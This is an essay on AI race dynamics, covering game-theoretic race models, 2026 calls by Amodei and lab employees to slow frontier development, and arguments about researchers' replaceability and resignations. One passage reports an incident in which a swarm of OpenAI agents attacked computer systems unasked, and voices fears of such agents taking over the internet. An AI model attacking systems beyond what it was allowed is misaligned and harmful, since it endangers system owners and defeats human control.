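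*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

and the teams take full precautions if *µ* is at least *en*. The chance of disaster, 1 − *s*, therefore rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins and has to worry only about the runner-up. With a lead of Δ it chooses safety Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. There is a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

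| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. They recommend merging teams, building trust between them and steering research toward methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

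In this model, every team has already entered the race, none can leave, and each sets its level of safety only once. The model therefore explains well why builders might be careless, but it can't show that anyone has to build the AI.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives firms more freedom, letting two firms speed up, slow down or stop at any time while seeing each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Advancing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*.

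In the simplest version, the yearly risk is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is not stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, both joint racing and joint pacing are stable, as in the two-laboratory game with a reward of 2.

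If, for example, *α* is 30% a year, *β* is 20% and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 5% and 15% a year. Two profit-seeking firms would then keep racing at a 4% yearly risk of a disaster that destroyed them both, a risk most people outside the firms would presumably consider far too high. The firms in the model ignore harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of that harm into account.

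Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. A firm that can improve an internal AI model for some months before its rival sees the result can build a larger lead before the rival reacts, so at moderate risk pacing lasts only if the delay is short. Ignorance is safest in the 2013 model because the teams choose only once, so the leader can use information only to judge how much safety to give up. Here the firms can respond to each other, so they need information to know when to retaliate.

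*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also offers some evidence of how people behave in such games. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but built up a risk of a setback if they won. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

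Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after they did not find the effects they had predicted. The players were also risking their own winnings rather than other people's lives. But if executives react similarly, believing that a rival is racing may make them careless even if the belief is false.

### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable." He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor.

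The same essay allowed for what he called a slight moderation in the pace of AI development. Democratic governments could deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully. So even in January, he thought democracies could have some control over the pace if they first slowed their rivals.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

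The first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. A later copy has 1,386 names. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. He stressed that it was a request to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one, which made it easier to sign.

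Some signatories added comments that resemble a discussion of the two-laboratory game. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge matters if the reward for racing alone is low, because each laboratory will then pace if it is confident enough that the others will too. It helps much less in a true prisoner's dilemma, where laboratories may still race even if they all know that everyone wants to slow down. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

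In September, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

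Neither reason has to do with rivals becoming more cooperative. Amodei had come to think that racing was more dangerous, which in the two-laboratory game lowers the reward for it. He also wanted to change the other numbers. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
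2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might forbid an agreement.
3. The United States and its allies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Amodei also defended not having slowed down in 2023, when the open letter asked for a six-month pause. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument for saving a pause until it is most useful, but it leaves out that a pause in 2023 could have let companies and governments practice verification when mistakes would have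 done less harm and fewer companies could have broken the agreement.

### Replies from rivals and governments

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon said they supported the proposal. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Public concern was already high, partly because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

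Alberto concluded from this that a slowdown would not happen, because companies were afraid but governments were not. The usual argument from competition reverses these roles, with companies driving the race and governments struggling to restrain them. If the main rivals all wanted to slow down, a large part of the obstacle by September was that no body could hold them to it. But a laboratory can support a proposal without giving anything up, and one in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone else to slow down.

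The governments' positions were also less fixed than these first replies suggest. Amodei later noted that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide measures similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither requires anyone to slow down, but both could help governments and companies learn what their rivals are doing, and nobody could enforce an agreement without that knowledge.

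In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but insists that nothing about its future is inevitable, because regulation can change what is profitable. He is unconvinced by Anthropic's plan to slow the race, noting that the company was winning and that every part of the plan would benefit it. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern was probably genuine, but writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

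Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would remain independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government backs them, but evaluators at an AI company would be there with the company's permission, working beside people who earn several times as much and whose jobs they might want. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. His objection is serious because the companies can't trust one another unless they all trust the inspectors. But it shows only that the inspectors should answer to someone other than the companies, not that pacing is impossible.

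### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic went further on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports him saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with safety by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving over a hundred more staff.

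The delay probably has very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic had not stopped its other research, so most of the work that leads to better models could continue.

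Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it to help develop more capable ones. He wanted the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. These waits matter more because they interrupt the process by which AI speeds up its own development:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
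| 14-day wait after every model | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every model | about 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had asked for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90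 kilometers an hour to 50 instead of stopping. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85.

These estimates show that this particular delay was small, but they don't show that a company acting alone can achieve nothing. They also don't show that a company can slow down alone without serious harm to its business, because losing a few days of progress hardly tests that. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets punish any company that slows down. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* mentions another possible cause. The shares were joining global stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

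A stronger objection in *Same Song, New Ticker* is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and will not see training begin. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to its business. False statements there would carry legal penalties, so the blog's author accepts that Anthropic postponed something. That may be enough for investors, but a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would need to know much more.

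Anthropic had given up more earlier in the year. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said in October that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. By the end of November it was also keeping some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. But it kept releasing products, as Tech Trenches points out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

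Anthropic could therefore withhold a finished model from the public while rivals kept selling theirs. But a company can still use a withheld model in its own research, and any business might hold back a product that could damage its reputation. These decisions show that competition does not dictate every release, but they are weaker evidence that a company would give up its place at the frontier.

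Amodei believes that one company can change the others' behavior through what he calls a race to the top, which the two-laboratory game leaves out. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so pushes others to do both. If a company can influence its rivals this much in either direction, its head can't also say that the company's choices make no difference.

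### Whether there is a race with China

People who say the United States cannot stop developing AI now most often argue that Chinese companies might not slow down even if every American company agreed to. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that even talking about a race could do harm, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes it harder for countries to cooperate. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive for superintelligence, which would mean that the race is partly a story told by the competitors themselves.

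The two-laboratory game shows how such a story could become true. Even when the reward for racing alone is only 2, a laboratory that feels sure its rival will race does better by racing too. The rival sees this and concludes that its suspicion was right. Each side then has good evidence that the other is racing, although both would have preferred to pace.

But the story can matter even if it is only partly true. Chinese companies build advanced models, whatever their government's aims, and those aims could change if the United States stopped and left an opening. China's ability to use that opening depends a good deal on computing power.

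In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. It describes the democracies' lead in computing as substantial and says their main task is to avoid squandering it. Anthropic uses this as a reason to tighten export controls, but the lead could equally be a reason to think there is time to spare.

It is less clear how much time the American lead allows. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese companies kept their usual pace, a complete stop of six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead, and the extra year or two he wanted in September would use up all of it. To get that much time, the United States would have to slow China with export controls or persuade it to slow down as well. Lifland favors persuasion. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown,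 far more than the American lead allows. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a version of this, in which the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that nobody cheats. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the scenario as a bit like a fairy tale, in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside. Governments that didn't trust one another have agreed to give up dangerous technologies before, but seldom one they expected to be worth trillions of dollars.

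In the November essay, Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason concerns competition, and it applies only to a pause that China does not join. The other two would hold even if every laboratory were willing to stop.

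Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. If he would, he is in something like the prisoner's dilemma, which better inspections and a treaty could resolve. If he would not, a treaty would remove only the first obstacle he mentions, and Anthropic would keep building AI because Amodei thinks it should.

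## "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Amodei could postpone a training run because he runs the company. An employee can withhold only her own labor, and she may suspect that the work would go on much the same without her.

Geoffrey Hinton has given two different explanations for working on a technology he expected people to misuse. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, he told Nick Bostrom that he didn't expect AI before 2070 and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

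When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, at the age of 75, part of him regretted his life's work. He told Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The excuse may be true even if it wasn't his motive. But he hasn't always relied on it. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which paid for most American AI research at the time. Plenty of other researchers would take that money, so the same excuse would have justified staying.

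Joseph Weizenbaum rejected such excuses long before Hinton offered one. He was a refugee from Nazi Germany who became a professor at MIT, and he was disturbed to see people confide in ELIZA, his chatbot. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recounts his fear that people who trusted computers over their own judgment would also surrender to the political and commercial forces that direct technology. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility, and he insisted that "in fact, there are actors!"

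Weizenbaum opposed projects such as automatic speech recognition, which he thought would make it much easier for governments to listen in on conversations. Other people built it anyway, and it is now standard on smartphones. He was writing about who is responsible for a technology, not whether it would arrive, so its arrival doesn't refute him. In a later book he complained that technology spreads responsibility so widely that nobody has any, according to House of Ethics' *Islands in the Cyberstream*.

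The argument that Hinton used and Weizenbaum rejected has four steps:

1. If I don't do this work, another person will.
2. That person will do it as soon and as well as I would.
3. I answer only for the difference I make.
4. So refusing is pointless, and I do nothing wrong by taking part.

### How replaceable a researcher is

Maurice Chiodo, who teaches a course on ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, has been warning students about this argument since 2015. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) discusses it under the title "If you don't do it, someone else *might* (or might not)". A replacement may be hard to find, slow or less skilled. Chiodo's own course is an example of work that nobody else was waiting to do. He suggested to colleagues that the faculty arrange seminars on ethics, but almost none of them were interested, so he gave the lectures himself.

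The best evidence about what happens when a field loses a leading researcher comes from biology. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compares the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After such a death, the scientist's former collaborators published much less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with them published about 8% more. Within five years, this increase had made up for the collaborators' decline.

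This supports the claim that somebody else will do the work, but only if "the work" means a certain number of papers. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were more likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership of the field, so they were doing work the star might have discouraged rather than finishing his. If Hinton had given up research in 1990, others would no doubt have kept publishing about machine learning, but fewer of them might have chosen neural networks. Metz notes that few researchers believed in the idea when Hinton took it up in 1972. Hinton's excuse is much more convincing for his work in 2012, when other groups were close behind, than for the forty years before.

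A star scientist's death also affected close collaborators for longer than it affected the field. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% after a star died unexpectedly, and did not recover. This suggests that an AI laboratory may suffer for years from a departure that the field soon makes up for.

Pay is another way to test the claim. A company that could get an equally good researcher at an ordinary salary would have no reason to offer more. Drago repeats a report that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he turned it down, had to add about $500 million to win him over. Meta disputed the reported terms, but the best-known researchers do earn enormous sums. Drago concludes that talent, more than money, limits progress in AI.

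He is probably right that companies find these people hard to replace. But a researcher can be worth far more to one company than to the field. Suppose a three-month lead over its rivals is worth $2 billion to a company. It could sensibly pay $1 billion to a researcher who would give it that lead, even if the rivals would reach the same point three months later without him. High pay is therefore good evidence that a replacement would do the work less well for that employer, but much weaker evidence that AI would arrive later without that researcher.

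A simple calculation gives a sense of how much later. Suppose that a project would take 1,000 equally productive researchers one year, and that one of them leaves at the start. The other 999 need 1000/999 of a year, so they finish about nine hours late. In general, if the person who leaves would have done a share *q* of the work and nobody takes her place, a one-year project takes longer by

*q*/(1 − *q*) years

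| Who leaves a one-year project | Delay |
|---|---|
| One of 1,000 equal researchers, replaced after three months | 2 hours |
| One of 1,000 equal researchers, never replaced | 9 hours |
| One researcher ten times as productive as each of the other 999 | 3.7 days |
| One of three equal researchers | 6 months |

The formula assumes that total output is the sum of each person's output. If the project is short of chips rather than people, the delay is even smaller. The delay is larger if the person who leaves would have had an idea that nobody else would have found for years, but such ideas are rare. If AI continues to take over research, a departing engineer's replacement may be a copy of the model she helped train.

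The last row describes a group like the three-member Toronto team that won the 2012 image contest. An early researcher could therefore affect a project's timetable far more than an equally talented person who joins a large laboratory today. For most current staff, it is close to true that someone else would do the work about as soon.

### Whether only the difference counts

Even a nine-hour delay could matter, because AI could affect everyone alive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI reliably do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If such a disaster is coming, the delay gives 8 billion people nine more hours each, or about 8 million years of life in total. At a 10% chance of disaster, it adds an average of about 800,000 years of life, equal to 10,000 lives of eighty years.

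The same arithmetic can support building AI faster. About 60 million people die every year, or some 60,000 every nine hours. If AI could prevent one death in ten, a nine-hour delay would mean about 6,000 more deaths. Neither this figure nor the earlier one is a serious estimate, since nobody knows the probabilities, but both show that someone who is responsible only for the difference she makes can still be responsible for a great deal. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered it a mistake in moral arithmetic to ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people. Refusing to build AI is pointless only if it makes no difference or the stakes are low, and few people at frontier laboratories think the stakes are low.

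Suppose, though, that if a researcher refused, someone else would do exactly the same work, so the refusal would make no difference. Philosophers have argued about such cases for half a century.

Bernard Williams gave an example of this argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health, has small children, and can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on whether or not he joins. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

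If people are responsible only for the difference they make, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought George would be right to refuse, because each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George has to give the zealous chemist's future actions the same weight as his own, his deepest convictions count for nothing whenever someone else is prepared to act against them.

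The obvious objection is that George's integrity does nothing for the victims of the weapons, who would prefer that he, the slower chemist, take the job. Jonathan Glover raised a similar worry in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) about Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that a lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. Glover suspected that people who live by this principle care too much about their own virtue and too little about what happens to others. He thought people should decide by consequences, but that they often count them badly, for instance by leaving out the example a refusal sets.

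Glover illustrated another way of miscounting with a story about a village. A hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the larger harm it contributes to.

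Parfit developed the same idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. His argument applies to a frontier laboratory where each of a thousand engineers brings a dangerous machine nine hours closer. None of them can deny having a part in it merely because nine hours is too little to notice.

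It fits less well when one person does the work and another only stands ready to take over. The second person hasn't done anything yet, so there is no set of acts to which both contribute. Ordinary moral judgment supports Weizenbaum here. A hired killer cannot excuse himself by proving that his client had another killer available. Someone who steals from an unlocked house is still a thief, even if another thief was sure to come before morning.

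These examples separate two conclusions that the fourth step treats as one. If a replacement is certain, refusing may prevent nothing, but that doesn't make taking part blameless. Hinton can reasonably take comfort in the thought that the world would look much the same without his work, but he would need a different argument to show that he bears no responsibility for what he did.

The replaceability argument is also somewhat circular. An engineer is replaceable only if other people are willing to take her job, and many of them are willing because they think they are replaceable too. Each is right that the others would do the work, so they all stay. If enough of them had the same scruples and acted on them, the prediction that someone else will build it would be false.

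### Rotblat, Hinton and Coxon

The physicist Joseph Rotblat began working on the atomic bomb in Britain in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one. He thought the only defense was the threat of retaliation. Early in 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where Oppenheimer's laboratory was designing the weapon. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their project. He no longer had a reason to take part, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

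The others finished the bomb without him and tested it less than seven months after he left. Security officials had let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so he couldn't set an example. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that the most common reason the others gave for staying was scientific curiosity, which is close to what Hinton told Bostrom.

Rotblat had more influence after the war. He took up medical physics, signed the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war, and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately. The conferences contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and in 1995 he and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Leaving Los Alamos gave him unusual authority, though physicists who had stayed until the end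 also campaigned for arms control.

Google lost little research when Hinton left in 2023. He had worked there part-time for a decade, and he said he was leaving to speak freely about the dangers of AI, as CNN reported. Google introduced its Gemini models seven months later. His departure mainly changed what the public heard. Hinton hadn't signed that spring's open letters about AI because he did not want to criticize Google or other companies until he had quit. The New Yorker's *ARE WE DOOMED* (2024) described him as a public authority on the threats from AI. He has not used this position to argue that people can stop AI. The headline of an interview with him, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, quotes him as saying that it is "far too late" to do so.

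Jacob Coxon was far less well known when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares two months before they would have started to vest. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he expected the pressure to race to force companies to cut corners.

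He accepted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He tried to change what other people did through his posts. He called for coordination between labs, perhaps including "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports. He also addressed the replaceability argument, asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway or use the moment to demand different conditions, according to the translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

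His first post had more than 115 million views in about a day. By the end of the week, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei had published his essay calling for a slower pace. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that researchers at several companies took the resignation as a cue to speak publicly, and quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public".

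It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. More than a thousand employees had already asked for help in coordinating a slowdown in July, and OpenAI had halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to pause advanced AI development the week before Coxon resigned, according to Common Dreams. Amodei gave other reasons for his essay, including the attack by OpenAI's agents. Coxon may well have led some people to make their statements sooner, and he certainly drew a larger audience to them. But he didn't persuade the White House. Business Today (2026) reports that President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and that Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

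Other people left with far less public attention. Jonathan Richard Schwarz quit Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies because he was worried about how much power they were gathering. Alex Turner left DeepMind in June 2026. Common Dreams mentions both men only because they commented after Coxon's resignation. Stories about influential resignations are therefore a biased sample, since people seldom hear about resignations that changed nothing.

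Even so, a small chance of influencing other people can matter more than the lost labor. If a researcher's resignation has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a six-month slowdown, its expected effect is a delay of about nine hours, the same as permanently removing one researcher out of a thousand. Her replacement can continue her research but can't give the same warning, which other people find credible partly because she gave something up to make it. Rotblat lost most of this influence at first by agreeing to keep quiet.

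Researchers can sometimes speak out without leaving. Hubinger kept his job after replying publicly that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

### Building AI to make it safer

Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build AI themselves. Altman had reasoned similarly before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public during a lawsuit between them, he wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first."

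In this argument, the builder is both powerless and important, which critics sometimes call a contradiction. The builder can be both if AI is certain to arrive but how it arrives is still open. Similarly, a good engineer can make a bridge less likely to fall down even if the town is certain to build it.

Hinton consoled himself with the thought that he made no difference. Amodei claims that his company makes a large one, since he says Anthropic was founded on the belief that it could lower the total risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. Anthropic deserves credit for the harm it prevents if that is true, but if the company has instead added to the risk, its leaders can't excuse themselves by saying that the same thing would have happened without them.

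A builder who takes part also tends to speed AI up. Suppose that she lowers the chance of disaster by *b* percentage points through her own care, but brings AI forward by *d* years, and that each lost year of preparation adds *a* points to the risk. She makes AI safer only if

*b* > *a* × *d*

If she lowers the risk by 2 points but brings AI forward by six months, and a year of preparation would lower the risk by 5 points, she has raised it by half a point overall. To show that *b* is large, she needs evidence about the rest of the field, not just careful work on her own models. That evidence includes what rivals would have built without her and how much sooner they built it because of her.

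In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. This is the kind of influence on other companies that Amodei has in mind. However, METR had been urging companies to adopt such policies, so another company might have gone first if Anthropic hadn't. People who argue that someone else would have built the model have to consider that possibility too.

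Companies have stronger commercial reasons to make models more capable than to make them safe, so there are probably fewer people ready to step into safety research, and a researcher could be harder to replace there. But safety and capabilities research are hard to separate. In 2017 a team that included Amodei showed how to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior, partly in the hope of making them safer. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which brought a large amount of money into the AI race.

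The history of the AI laboratories is another reason for doubt. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with AGI. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted to build AI more carefully. Musk later started xAI, which he also presented as a safer alternative. Each founder may have been sincere, and one may even have been right, but several companies are now in a race that each founder hoped to make safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams generally mean more danger.

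Someone who builds AI to make it safer should be able to say what would change her mind. Rotblat, for example, worked on the bomb because Germany might get one, and he left when he learned that it wouldn't. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a similar condition, a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry.

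That reason could be correct, but it would apply at almost any level of risk if the rivals were worse. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but not what evidence would persuade him. Coxon proposed a stricter standard in his thread. He thought hurrying through alignment research during a race should require extraordinary confidence that no better course was available.

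An employee can apply a smaller version of the same test to her own job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so staying could have made AI safer only indirectly, for example by helping a careful company keep its lead. Hubinger works on alignment, so his case for staying is more direct, but it still depends on whether Anthropic would otherwise have hired someone just as good and whether the company acts on what his team finds.

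## How much say researchers have inside their institutions

Hubinger chose to stay at Anthropic, but other people decide much of what happens to his work. A researcher's work involves at least four decisions: whether to enter the field, which problem to work on, how to build the system and whether to release it. The researcher may have almost complete control over one of these and none over another.

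### Who decides what

| Decision | In a university | In a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter the field | The student, if a department admits her | The applicant, if the company hires her |
| Which problem to work on | The professor, within what funders will pay for | Research leaders, who share out the computing power |
| How to build the system | The research group | Engineers for most details, executives for budgets, deadlines and safety rules |
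| Whether to release it | The researchers themselves | Executives, and sometimes a government |

A tenured professor can drop a subject whenever she likes. Her doctoral students have less freedom, because they usually work on whatever her grants cover. Once they have a result, they can post the paper and the code without asking anyone. AI research has rarely had to pass an ethics review, according to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025).

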